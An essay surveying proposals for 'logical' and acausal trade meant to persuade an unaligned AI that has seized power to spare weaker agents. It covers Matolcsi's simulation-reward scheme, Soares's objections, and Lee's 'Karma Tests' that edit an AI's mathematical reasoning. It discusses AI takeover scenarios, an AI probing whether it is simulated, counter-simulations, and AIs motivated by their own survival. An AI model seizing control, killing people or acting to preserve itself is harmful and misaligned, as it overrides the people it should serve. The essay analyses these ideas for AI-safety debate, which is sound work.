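# Trade across logical counterfactuals: can deals with logically impossible worlds protect weak agents?

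## The question and the ideas it rests on

Logical trade is a proposed kind of cooperation between agents who can never meet. At least one of them would exist, or would hold power, only if some truth of mathematics or logic were different. Most discussion of it has been in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, so the literature is small and rather informal, though the decision theory behind it is older and more carefully developed.

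The idea arose from a problem in which one agent has gained all the power in its world. That agent might be a conquering state or, in the case these writers mostly have in mind, an AI that has taken over. The weaker agents cannot resist it, and they cannot repay it for sparing them because it can simply take anything they could offer. It does not care about them either. The claim is that it should still spare them and leave them a small share of what it now owns, because agents elsewhere would reward it for doing so. In the strangest version of the claim, "elsewhere" includes logically impossible worlds, such as one where seven is an even number.

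### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on LessWrong, illustrates it with two agents, one that values time above everything and one that values space above everything. Call them T and S, and suppose that T's region has plenty of space and hardly any time, while S's has plenty of time and hardly any space. T can use its region for its own goal and get 1 unit of what it values, or use it for S's goal and produce 10 units of what S values (the numbers are only for illustration). S has the same choice in reverse. Each ends with 1 unit if both pursue their own goals, and with 10 if both pursue the other's.

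The two agents exchange no messages. An agent that considers only what its own act causes will keep its region, because keeping it adds 1 whatever the other agent does, and two such agents end up with 1 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose S gives if and only if it predicts that T will give. By giving, T loses 1 for certain and gains 10 with probability *p*, the probability that S exists, predicts T correctly and gives in return. T should therefore give if 10*p* is greater than 1, which means if it thinks *p* is above one in ten.

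For the exchange to hold, T needs reason to think that a partner like S exists, can predict T and will act on the prediction. T also needs a fair idea of what S values, and S needs all of this about T. The page lists several ways to form these beliefs. One agent might know the other's source code, know that the two are built alike, or simulate the other. It may even be enough to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal, and to work out what such an agent would do. Reputation and enforcement play no part. If T were going to back out at the last moment, after S had committed itself, a good enough predictor would have foreseen it and kept its region.

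Trade also requires the weaker side to offer something worth the stronger side's trouble. The weak agents in the opening problem can't do this, so any reward for sparing them must come from a third party who has power elsewhere and happens to care what becomes of them. Whether trade can protect them therefore depends heavily on what "elsewhere" means.

### Another place, another possibility, an impossibility

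Suppose a quantum event, such as the decay of an atom, decides a coin toss. On Hugh Everett's many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, both results happen, each in its own branch. A branch is one of many histories that exist side by side, each with a weight. An agent who sees heads can never reach the tails branch, but that branch has agents in it too. The same is true of a region of space so distant that its light will never reach us. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) considers cooperation with such unreachable agents. He argues that taking the values of distant civilisations into account makes it more likely that they do the same for ours.

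If instead there is only one history, and the coin landed heads in it, then the world with tails does not exist, though it was logically possible. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay "Counterfactual trade", posted to LessWrong on 9 March 2015, is about bargains with agents in such worlds. He imagines A and B living in one scenario, and a second scenario that A can easily imagine, which contains A′, who is much like A, and B′, who is much like B. B′ can imagine the first scenario just as easily. A can then help B, predicting that B′ would help A′, provided that A cares about A′ and B′ cares about B. Trading with the world in which the positions are reversed leads roughly to the rule that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that people could hold the rule for this reason, not that they do. He thought the same mechanism might explain why people feel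 less obliged to strangers than to neighbours, since it is easier to picture changing places with a neighbour.

One reader asked what reversal could mean for a slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States, since no world much like that one has the owner and slave swapped. Cotton-Barratt conceded that a counterfactual that is hard to pin down will be less salient, so an agent will be less confident of having a partner there and will want better terms before giving anything up. Another reader could not see how anyone trades with a figment of their own imagination. Cotton-Barratt replied that the partner may really exist somewhere in a large multiverse, which would make the possible world an actual place. Alternatively, acting as if one traded with the figment may be a workable rule of thumb that leaves everyone who follows it better off. In that case the partner's world is still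 imaginary, so the benefit has to come from real people who follow the same rule.

He also expected that enough of this trade would move the interests of many agents towards a weighted average. That average might not favour weak agents, because it would give less weight to agents who could not or would not trade and more weight to those who might have had more power to affect the world.

The coin can be replaced with a digit of pi so far along, say at decimal place 10^40, that nobody has computed it. Even and odd look equally likely, just as heads and tails did. But the digit is the same in every branch and every possible world, so if it is odd, it could not have been even anywhere. The digit is a logical fact, meaning a truth fixed by mathematics or logic alone, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A logical counterfactual is the supposition that such a fact is different, and the world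 it describes is a logically counterfactual world. Logical trade is acausal trade in which at least one party would exist or hold power only in such a world.

Weak agents might need a trading partner in a logically impossible world because a logical fact, rather than luck, may decide who wins. If the powerful agent won by luck, there are branches, or at least possible worlds, where the losers were luckier and have something to offer in trade. But giving an AI far more capable than any human the goals its makers intended, for instance, might be so hard, as a matter of mathematics, that nobody in any possible world manages it in time. Then the losers have no luckier counterparts in any branch, and a world with a friend of the weak in charge would have to be a logically counterfactual one.

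### Uncertainty about logic, policies, and paperclips

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a logical fact that comes from not having done, or not being able to do, the reasoning that would settle it. Textbook probability theory can't represent it, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth from the start. Real reasoners have limited time, so someone who must bet today on whether that distant digit of pi is even would do well to treat it as a fair coin. Similarly, mathematicians hold opinions of varying strength about whether P equals NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Thinking removes this kind of uncertainty. A person can go from one half to certainty about the digit by calculating it, without observing anything new about the outside world.

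An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, the probabilities it assigned before taking the evidence into account, even after it learns which case it is in. In a standard illustration, an agent faces two transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large one holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small box alone; otherwise it is empty. If the agent sees the large box full, taking both would bring in an extra $1,000, so an agent that judges single acts by what they cause will take both. But an agent disposed to do so would almost never see the large box full, and would usually get only $1,000. The updateless agent picks the policy with the better result over all the cases, so it leaves the small box. *Coherent Care* describes updateless theory as evaluating policies and its rivals as evaluating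 acts. Updatelessness is attractive for trade with worlds that do not exist because an updateless agent that would have agreed beforehand to give up a little where it wins, in return for something where it loses, still gives up that little once it knows it has won.

The paperclip maximiser is the stock example of a powerful agent whose only goal, here the number of paperclips, has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used it in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on his blog. Yudkowsky's claim was that such an agent does not hate people, but they consist of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. It is the hard case in discussions of trade because it has no mercy to appeal to and, on the usual assumption, values every additional paperclip equally, so it loses paperclips by leaving any planet alone. But it has reason to trade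 with anyone who can credibly offer it more paperclips than it gives up.

### How the proposal took shape

Douglas Hofstadter had already coined the word "superrationality" for cooperation between players who each expect the others to reason as they do. In one of his games, twenty strangers can win a billion dollars, but only if exactly one of them asks for it. If they all reason alike, their best strategy is for each to ask with probability one in twenty, which gives a little under a two in five chance that someone gets the money. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) tried to ground ethics in this idea. It argues for what the reviewer Tom Clark describes as a "subjunctive means-end relation" between an act and a desired state of affairs that the act does not cause. Clark admitted that the argument had not become intuitive to him on a first pass. In a talk three years later, Drescher added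 that the person you help need not be the person who helps you, a point that trade on behalf of the weak depends on.

Rolf Nelson brought the idea to AI in 2007 on the SL4 mailing list. He suggested publicly promising that if a friendly AI came to power, its makers would have it create a copy of the hostile AI that might have arisen instead, with the same observations. They would let the copy finish its work if it held back from destroying mankind, and switch it off otherwise. A real hostile AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it was not the copy. Other participants recast this threat as an exchange between friendly and hostile AIs. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) noted a forerunner in philosophy. Elga had argued in 2004 that a rational Dr. Evil, unsure whether he was himself or a duplicate facing torture, should let the threat deter him, though Elga was not entirely comfortable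 with the conclusion. According to the same blog, the scheme could fail on an AI in half a dozen ways and its chance of success was small, but it might be worth trying.

Cotton-Barratt's essay followed in 2015. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (2022) argued against the belief that agents with the right decision theory are genial towards one another, and against the hope, based on it, that a paperclip maximiser would leave humanity a few stars. David Matolcsi (2024) replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* with a revised version of the simulation scheme that he thought Soares had not refuted.

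On 18 April 2025, Knight Lee proposed in *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* to extend such bargains to worlds where mathematics and logic appear different. Matolcsi replied in the comments that he found the concept interesting. By the end of the exchange he agreed that trade across logical counterfactuals is worth trying eventually, but he expected it to be very hard and saw "a decent chance that it basically won't work at all".

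Their disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether a deal is possible, which requires a partner with something to give and a reason for the powerful agent to want it. The second is what the partner would ask for if so, and whether an agent in this world could find that out when the partner's world may not share its logic. The third is whether both sides would settle on the same terms and keep to them without communicating.

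## The ordinary bargain: paying a victor from worlds where the weak side won

The most developed plan for protecting weak agents through acausal trade involves only logically possible worlds. In this plan, people who kept control of their future would reward an AI that took control from people like them. Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise was an early version. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture", meaning that an AI which thinks it may be in a simulation might act to please whoever runs it. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* also uses simulations, but it relies on rewarding a simulated AI that behaves well, whereas Nelson would have switched off one that misbehaved.

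### How the scheme works

Suppose humans build a powerful AI that shares their aims, then settle a large part of the universe. They spend a small share of their resources simulating societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough that an AI just clever enough to seize its world can't tell it is in one. If computers can't run such simulations, Matolcsi would use real planets under a false sky, where life evolves and eventually builds its own AI.

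In some of these worlds an AI takes over, and the humans outside watch it. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave its humans unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If the humans outside find that it has done this properly, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it can use for anything except torturing someone. An AI that harms its humans, or that starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, gets at most a server to run on.

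The AI must make the binding rewrite early, while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. A young AI may think this quite likely, but it will think it less likely as it spreads through space, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much. If it could wait until then to decide, it would have little reason to spare anyone. A real AI that reasons this way and binds itself early still ends up with the whole reachable universe except for one planet.

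Matolcsi also gave rough figures for how the reward would vary with the AI's behavior. He would subtract from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. An AI that left only some humans alive and free would still get two planets, as would one that killed everybody but kept running scans of their brains. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind could earn another ten. He doubted, though, that these terms would prevent much killing during the takeover, because losing a few planets won't deter an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they make it more likely to win a universe.

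### When the AI should accept

Let *q* be the AI's probability that it is in a simulation whose makers will pay. Consider an AI that values planets linearly, so that ten are worth exactly ten times as much to it as one. By sparing its humans it gains 10 planets with probability *q* and loses 1 planet with probability 1 − *q*. It should therefore spare them if

10*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* > 1/11.

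More generally, if the reward is *r* planets and sparing the humans means giving up *c* planets, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *r*). When *c* is 1, a reward of 100 planets would lower the threshold to 1/101.

The humans can raise *q* by running more simulations. Let *w* be the share of branches in which they win, counting each branch by its weight, and let *N* be the number of simulated takeovers they run in each of those branches. The real takeovers have a total weight of 1 − *w* and the simulated ones a total weight of *wN*. An AI that thinks itself equally likely to be any of them, in proportion to weight, will conclude that

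*q* = *wN* / (*wN* + 1 − *w*).

If humans win in one branch in a hundred and run a single simulation each time, *q* is 1/100 and the AI refuses. Ten simulations raise *q* to about 0.092, just over the threshold, and a thousand raise it to 0.91.

This way of counting assumes that the AI cares which copy it is. A paperclip maximiser that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches doesn't need to ask. To see what matters to it, put the formula for *q* into the condition 10*q* > 1 − *q*. The result is 10*wN* > 1 − *w*, and 10*N* is simply the total number of planets that the winners hand over in each branch where they win. Calling that total *R*, and letting the cost of sparing be *c* again, the condition becomes

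*wR* > (1 − *w*)*c*.

Without the simulations, this is an acausal trade. The AI gives up *c* in the branches where it won and receives *R* in the branches where the humans won. If humans win half the time, *R* has to be a little over one planet for each planet spared. It has to be over 4 planets if they win a fifth of the time and over 99 if they win one time in a hundred. Even if they win one time in a million, *R* is about a million planets, which is very little for a civilisation that owns billions of galaxies.

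Nate Soares made the same point about simulations in the comments on Matolcsi's post, using an example in which humans survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion simulations there. An AI that estimates its odds of being in a simulation will put them at 1,000 to 1. But an AI that counts paperclips will weight everything in the surviving branch at only one in a billion, so it won't give up a universe for anything the survivors can offer. Soares had assumed that the AI was being asked for a universe, and when another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for one planet, Soares agreed that this changed the answer. A trillion transfers of ten planets each, at a weight of one in a billion, are worth 10,000 planets to the AI, and it gives up one.

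Matolcsi accepted that the simulations add nothing if the AI is a consistent maximiser that already takes acausal trade seriously. He wanted to run them anyway because the first AI to take over might not be one. Giving ten planets to each of a million simulated AIs takes no more planets than giving ten million to one AI, and it might also persuade an AI that only considers whether it is probably in a simulation.

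### What the payer has to value

The winners have to gain from the trade as well. Let *v* be the value to them of one more planet of their own, and *V* the value to them of an Earth whose people survive in a branch where the AI won. They should pay *R* if (1 − *w*)*V* is greater than *wRv*. The AI accepts only if *wR* is greater than (1 − *w*)*c*. Some price satisfies both sides exactly when

*V* > *cv*,

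so the winners must value the saved Earth more than *c* extra planets of their own. Their chance of winning has cancelled out. It affects the size of the bill, and so whether they can afford it, but not whether the exchange is worth making at a price they can afford.

Such a payer has diminishing returns on planets, so the planet that keeps humanity alive in some branch matters far more to it than the billionth planet it adds elsewhere. Someone who already owns a galaxy and wishes that people like their family had not died would easily meet the condition. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, would not meet it, because they value a planet full of happy people the same wherever it is. For them *V* is no greater than *v*, *c* is at least one planet, and giving up ten planets to save one is a loss. Matolcsi agreed that total utilitarians should refuse, and he had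 some sympathy with them. He compared his own moral views to a parliament in which the utilitarian members would vote against the deal but be outvoted by the members who don't want his friends killed.

Some winners could get what they want using fewer resources. One commenter suggested that they could simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to die and bring them into the winners' own world, without giving an AI anything. Only winners who want the humans to go on living where they are need the trade. Even for them, the trade moves resources from lucky branches to unlucky ones without increasing the weak side's total. Another commenter inferred that the trade can't replace the work of making a good outcome more likely, since any bargaining power comes from the branches where that work succeeded.

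The cost *c* may be much larger than a planet. An AI in a hurry might turn all of Earth into a factory for space probes, and keeping Earth habitable would slow it down. According to figures that Matolcsi took from the philosopher Toby Ord, a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival civilisations that may be expanding towards us, he put the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. He thought people would give up that much too. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, the shares of about 80 people would cover it. Humans would have to give up more if they win less than half the time. An AI that had not yet secured its position might also fear that a year's delay would give someone time to build a rival, and that risk is harder to quantify.

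### Would the AI believe in the payment?

The agents in Soares's 2022 essay, like the updateless agent, take only the large box when a predictor has filled it. But they take both boxes if somebody fills the large one without predicting anything. Similarly, they defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. People who build an AI but can't tell whether it will repay them are in much the same position as the rock. They release the AI whether or not it would keep a bargain, so it gains nothing by keeping one.

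Soares also considered a plan in which the AI hands over half the universe and humans use part of that half to reward copies of it. If the humans pay back 1% of a universe, the AI ends up with 0.51 universes, when it could have kept the whole one. Matolcsi did not dispute any of this. In his scheme, the payment comes from branches where the humans won without the AI's help, and it depends on what the simulated AI does. The AI gets more of what it wants by cooperating, as Soares requires.

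It is less clear why the AI should expect a reward for mercy in particular. Soares asked why simulators wouldn't reward it for pursuing its own goal well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi answered that an AI on a simulated Earth would ask who was likely to simulate that moment in history, and that descendants of its humans would be an obvious guess. Some of those descendants might be hostile AIs, but he thought friendly ones had at least as much reason to revisit the period. He also hoped his post would serve as evidence, because if people unsure of winning wrote down such a plan, people in similar worlds who did win had probably written it down too. This seems a fair reason to take friendly simulators seriously, though it doesn't show how much probability the AI should give them.

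The surviving humans also have to offer something the victorious AI values, but they never met that AI and don't know whether it wants paperclips or giant gold obelisks. One commenter imagined that specifying an AI's goal took 100 bits, so that there were 2^100 possible goals, far too many to satisfy separately. Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to satisfy them all. The humans can use a quantum event to choose one AI at random, giving each AI the same probability it has of really arising. If a share *p* of victorious AIs want obelisks, the humans build obelisks in a share *p* of the branches they win. An obelisk maximiser then compares *wpR* with (1 − *w*)*pc*, and the *p* cancels. The reply depends on the humans being able to draw from the right distribution. Soares doubted that they could until an exchange with Matolcsi changed his mind.

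Friendly humans may face competition too. An AI in another branch might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the victor here turns one into staples, and that branch might have much more weight than any in which humans survive. Matolcsi thought such bids would rarely win Earth. A staple maximiser with linear values has no special interest in this planet, so it won't give more than one planet's worth of staples for it, adjusted for the branches' weights, while some humans would give much more. Soares expected the buyers to be aliens in the AI's own universe. The AI might scan human brains before destroying them and later sell the scans to aliens it met. This trade would have no acausal step, and what happened to the scanned people would depend on the aliens.

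After winning, the AI could also simulate many young AIs and reward those that ignored their humans, so that a young AI couldn't infer much from finding itself in what might be a simulation. A commenter who raised this noted that an AI that nearly always wins can do it in more branches. If humans win in one branch in a hundred, then for every 99 simulations they run in each of their branches, the AI needs only about one counter-simulation in each of its own to make the two kinds equally common. This seriously weakens the version of the argument that depends on *q*, but it doesn't affect the trade, because a paperclip maximiser that gives planets to its own copies is only moving paperclips around. The same commenter reached a similar conclusion and thought that the weak side's original chance of winning would set its share, which might give humanity a billion years or only one.

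### Offers and threats

Soares regarded a penalty like Nelson's as a threat, meaning a commitment to do something that leaves both agents worse off, made in order to change what the other agent does. An agent that gives in to threats will attract more of them, so he thought an agent with a good decision theory would ignore them. He added that a threat could work on such an agent only if the person making it would carry it out while knowing for certain that it would fail, which rules out anyone who makes the threat because it might work.

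The ten planets are an offer, not a threat, because an AI that refuses them loses nothing it would have had if the humans had never simulated it. Matolcsi wanted even uncooperative AIs to get a server so that they would be glad to have existed. But whether the scheme is a threat depends on what the AI cares about. If it cares about the average fortune of all its copies, and humans create a trillion copies that will do badly unless they obey, then an AI that refuses ends up with a lower average than if those copies had never existed. Soares thought this would turn the scheme back into a threat.

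Matolcsi came closer to the line himself in an extra proposal for AIs that care only about their own survival. A simulated AI of this kind would be certain to survive if it handed its world over to a successor that shared human values, but would have a 50% chance if it merely left the humans alone and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. Commenters objected that anyone in any branch could make such an AI a similar offer, so humans would have no special claim on what it owned. Matolcsi conceded that the extra proposal was likely to fail, but the ordinary offer of planets doesn't depend on it.

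### Would the winners pay?

Soares also doubted that people who had won would want to spend their winnings this way. He guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people have more fun together than apart. A reader of his essay answered that this stops being true long before the numbers reach a trillion, since nobody can get to know that many people. Matolcsi replied that the winners don't all have to agree, because a small minority who cared about the losing branches could use their own shares for the trade. He found it hard to call a future glorious if it had no such minority or forbade them to act.

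Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, raised a harder problem: people today can't bind what they will want after they have won. A child may promise to spend all his adult money on comic books, but the adult will ignore the promise. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million of a fortune on them. Dai was not persuaded. He replied that a small fraction seems trivial to people now because extra money makes less and less difference to them, but people who spend their wealth directly on what they ultimately value might care as much about the last part of it as the first. If they had become total utilitarians, they would see no point in the payment.

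Matolcsi had made the promise because he expected this. He worried that after a million safe years he would forget why ten good planets should go to a simulated AI. He later softened the promise, partly because acausal trade may also expose people to blackmail that nobody yet understands. He now promised to remember how frightening the earlier time had been, and to support the scheme if its only downside turned out to be losing a small part of the universe.

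However, the AI needs only an estimate of how likely the winners are to pay, not a binding promise. If that probability is *k*, the condition becomes *wkR* > (1 − *w*)*c*, so the minimum payment they must offer rises by a factor of 1/*k*. If *k* is 1/2, they have to offer twice as much, which they can easily do as long as *w* is not too small. Doubt about the winners would prevent the deal only if *k* were close to zero, and Matolcsi himself is some evidence that it isn't.

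### Seventy-five coincidences

All of this assumes that *w* is reasonably large. Many people who think that humanity has a 20% chance of controlling its AIs would set *w* to 0.2, in which case the AI needs to receive only four times what it gives up. Soares rejected that inference. He said that someone might put the chance that the speed of light can be exceeded above one in a billion without thinking that one photon in a billion exceeds it, because they are uncertain about a law that holds for every photon. Similarly, he thought that humanity's outcome is probably already settled the same way in nearly all the branches that start from here, and that people are uncertain about which way.

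He illustrated what this would do to the price. Suppose that victory requires 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to turn out the right way. Then

*w* = 2^−75 ≈ 2.6 × 10^−23,

and to buy one star from the AI the winners must pay (1 − *w*)/*w*, or about 4 × 10^22 stars. Whether they have that many depends on the size of the reachable universe. Knight Lee's proposal of 2025 puts it at 10^22 stars, so the winners could hand over everything and still have only about a quarter of the price. Soares's essay treats one star system as about 10^−24 of the total. On that figure the price is about 4% of what the winners own, and they could pay it, although Soares had offered 75 as roughly the point where they no longer could.

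The disagreement about size matters less than it seems to, because each additional coincidence doubles the price, so a universe a hundred times larger allows fewer than seven more. How much the AI gives up by sparing the humans matters more. Matolcsi asked for a planet instead of a star, and Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. But if sparing Earth delays the AI by a year, the AI might lose one part in 100 million of everything. The table gives the largest number of coincidences at which the price formula still allows a deal. It shows this first for winners who spend all they have, then for winners who spend one part in ten million, which Matolcsi thought people would readily give.

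| Cost to the AI of sparing the humans | Size of the reachable universe | Coincidences affordable with everything | Coincidences affordable with one part in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's delay (one part in 100 million) | Any | 26 | 3 |
| One star | 10^22 stars | 73 | 49 |
| One star | 10^24 stars | 79 | 56 |
| One planet, valued by its mass | 10^22 stars | 91 | 68 |
| One planet, valued by its mass | 10^24 stars | 98 | 74 |

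If the true loss is delay, the bargain fails long before the number of coincidences reaches 75. On a modest budget, it fails once humans win in fewer than about one in eleven branches.

Matolcsi thought that the real number of coincidences was far below 75. He also saw no reason to count only branches that split off today. Branches that split off 200 years ago also contain human civilisations, and some of those may have been wiser or better organised. Soares agreed that going back even 50 years would help a lot, since small quantum differences change who is born. But he thought that the further back the split, the less the survivors have in common with the people who lost, and the more lost populations they have to choose between. People whose branch split off recently have good reason to care, but in his view almost none of them survive.

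Greenblatt suggested that other species might contribute to the compensation. If evolved life controls 1% of all resources and spends a millionth of its share on rescuing the losers, that comes to one part in 100 million of everything. This would be ample to compensate the AI for a planet, and about enough to compensate it for a year's delay. Soares doubted that aliens would spend so much on strangers when they could spend it on creatures more like themselves.

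Matolcsi and Greenblatt also tried to show that Soares couldn't consistently believe his own figure of 2^−75. He worked on AI safety, so presumably he thought his work made some difference. Suppose his whole career reduced the chance of disaster by only one in ten billion. Whether he was born depended on a little quantum randomness a few decades ago, so that randomness must be able to shift the outcome in at least one branch in ten billion. That is about 2^−33, far more than 2^−75. If he thought his career made even less difference, they said, he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

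Soares replied that 2^−75 was the point at which the survivors could no longer buy a star. He hadn't meant it as an estimate of humanity's chances from today, although his best guess was still that saving a world that really was doomed would take more than 75 coincidences. He worked on AI safety because this world might be one where effort makes a difference, not for the sake of doomed worlds. Greenblatt had already admitted that the argument was untidy here. The benefit of someone's career is an average over everything they are unsure of, including facts about computer science that are the same in every branch, but the AI's price depends on the share of branches that humans win given the actual facts.

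Suppose mathematics determines whether controlling a powerful AI is easy or hard, and there is a 20% chance that it is easy. If it is easy, humans succeed in nearly all branches; if it is hard, they fail in nearly all of them. Averaged over both possibilities, humans win 20% of the time, and an AI that used this average would spare them for a little over four planets. But if the problem is easy, almost no branch contains a victorious AI to receive the planets, and if it is hard, almost no branch contains victorious humans to provide them. Whichever is true holds in every branch, so the real world cannot contain both many humans able to keep the bargain and many AIs that would accept it.

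## A proposal to reward kindness under altered mathematics

Knight Lee's proposal addresses the case where mathematics makes the weak side lose everywhere, which leaves nobody to reward the victor. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* starts from the possibility that the AI is wrong about the mathematics because somebody has tampered with its reasoning. Lee had read Soares's essay and thought its arguments didn't apply to such a simulation.

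### Editing a mind instead of mathematics

A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate a world with different physics, and creatures who evolved there would take that physics for granted. It couldn't do the same with arithmetic, because no program can make 2 + 2 equal 5. Lee instead imagines simulators who edit the creatures' thoughts, so that they never think about certain parts of mathematics and think about false versions instead. The simulators also edit what the creatures observe, so that every prediction from the false mathematics seems to come true. Lee calls this a Logical Counterfactual Simulation.

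He focuses on edits to "Kingmaker Logic", his name for the part of mathematics and logic that determines which agents end up ruling a universe. If it is a mathematical fact that giving a superintelligent AI the right goals is very hard, AIs with the wrong goals will rule. If animals with the minds of pigs could build a technological civilisation, pigs would rule, and nothing like a human would evolve.

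A Karma Test is a Logical Counterfactual Simulation in which the altered Kingmaker Logic leads some agent to believe that it has won for good and that nobody could challenge it unless mathematics were very different. The testers watch how it treats the weaker agents in its world. If it sets aside some resources for them, the testers introduce themselves and give it resources in the real world. If it treats them harshly, the testers are less generous to it, but they don't punish it severely, since they might be in a Karma Test themselves.

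Lee's fullest example is a simulated world ruled by a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry. Whenever the wizards try to understand the universe from first principles, the testers edit their reasoning so that they find a mathematical proof that magic should exist. The wizards can do what they like to the poor and weak. If they decide to torture someone, the testers take the victim out of the simulation and substitute an actor. A few people warn the wizards, without evidence, that they may be in a simulation. These people may sound just like victims begging for their lives. After a few years the testers bring the wizards out and tell them that magic isn't real. Wizards who showed a little more mercy get control of far more resources, while cruel ones become ordinary citizens, neither rewarded nor punished.

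After the warning, the wizards have considered that someone might be testing them, but they cannot confirm it or rule it out. Lee wants a real AI to be in the same position.

Lee gave two main reasons to run such tests. He thought humans value something like divine justice for its own sake and would enjoy seeing mercy rewarded. The tests would also give a real AI what he called "very weird philosophical evidence" that it might be in a test too. He added that this evidence would grow a little if more people just talked about the tests and intended to run them one day.

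### What a proof is worth to the ruler

Suppose a ruler initially thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is being tested by humans who kept control of their AIs. It then proves that humans lose control in every possible world. If nobody could have edited its reasoning, the proof would reduce that chance to zero, because no humans would be in control to run a test. But a ruler in a Karma Test would also find what looked like a proof, because the testers would have arranged it. Since the ruler should expect to find the proof whether or not it is being tested, finding it is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at one in a million.

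Lee returned to this point in late April 2025, in a comment on *Our Reality*, a post arguing that a paperclip maximiser is probably simulating our world. He considered an adversary that could "solve ontology", meaning map everything that exists, perhaps including every structure that mathematics allows. If it then found no testers on its map, an ordinary simulation scheme wouldn't influence its behaviour. But if testers might have edited its mathematics, it couldn't fully trust the map.

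The possibility of editing only preserves whatever probability the ruler already gave to testers, so a ruler that began at one in a trillion will still be there after the proof. A ruler that doubts mathematics this thoroughly also has trouble working out what the testers would reward, because they could have tampered with that reasoning too. This became Matolcsi's main worry about the proposal.

### When mercy pays

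Lee thought the mere possibility of a test could make it worthwhile for an AI to spend 0.0000001% of the universe on kindness to humans. On his figure of 10²² stars, that share is ten trillion stars, which he thought might be enough for trillions of utopias. He added that it would matter especially to anyone who cares about the average quality of life, because if humans and other feeling creatures lose everywhere, even so small a share could determine whether the average life is full of misery or happiness.

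Let *g* be the reward, measured as a share of the ruler's world. Let *q* be the probability that the ruler is dealing with testers who reward kindness, and *q*′ the probability that it is dealing with testers who would pay the same reward for the opposite. Sparing the weak costs 10⁻⁹ and brings in *qg* on average, while treating them harshly brings in *q*′*g*. A ruler that values resources linearly will therefore spare them if

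(*q* − *q*′)*g* > 10⁻⁹.

If the reward is a tenth of the ruler's world, *g* is 0.1 and *q* must exceed *q*′ by more than 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, which is roughly the chance of winning a large national lottery with one ticket. If leaving the weak alone also delays the ruler's expansion by a year, the ruler's loss could rise to one part in 100 million on Matolcsi's estimate, and the gap between *q* and *q*′ would have to be ten times as large.

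A ruler that puts the total chance of testers below 10⁻⁸ will refuse this reward, however kind it expects them to be. If testers are more likely than that, they need to lean only slightly towards kindness. For example, if *q*′ is one in a million, *q* needs to be only about 1% higher. But the ruler must have some reason to think that testers lean towards kindness. If they lean towards harshness, the possibility of testers is a further reason to be harsh.

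Most imaginable testers would want something else, such as a particular arrangement of pebbles. They don't affect the inequality unless their wishes conflict with sparing the weak, since a ruler that owns a universe could spend a billionth of it on pebbles and still spare the weak. *q*′ should include only the testers who would reward the ruler for destroying the weak or for spending everything on its own goal.

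It is harder to see why anyone would reward harshness than why someone afraid of total defeat would reward mercy. Lee also thought that beings who want others to suffer would be rare, because of how minds evolve. But a tester could belong in *q*′ without being cruel, for example because it admires efficiency, or because it won its own world and wants other winners to keep everything.

Lee considered rival offers, but only for ordinary simulations. He imagined an AI that judges each act by what it causes, and distant agents who want to reward it for serving them instead of humans. These agents gain nothing by rewarding the AI unless it can check that they do, which it could do by simulating them. But such an AI has no reason to start simulating strangers in search of a trade. The humans who built it have already told it about their own offer, so initially theirs is the only one it knows about.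 This argument is reasonable when the humans are present to make their offer. It helps much less with testers outside the mathematics the AI knows, because the AI hasn't heard from any of them, whether kind or harsh.

### A googolplex times more paperclips

The original post suggested a far larger reward than a tenth of a world. Lee wrote that kindness might earn the ruler a googolplex times more paperclips. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. He expected the testers' universe to be much larger than the one they simulate. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* also takes seriously the idea of much richer universes outside ours. Dai thought that if every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark hypothesized, simulations of our universe probably run in many others, including some with far more computing power.

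With *g* at a googolplex, almost any difference between *q* and *q*′ satisfies the inequality. The proposal therefore resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous sum. If you doubt him, he raises the sum until it outweighs your doubt. Lee called his own reward far more realistic, and he has a point, since a tester with a motive is more believable than a stranger without one.

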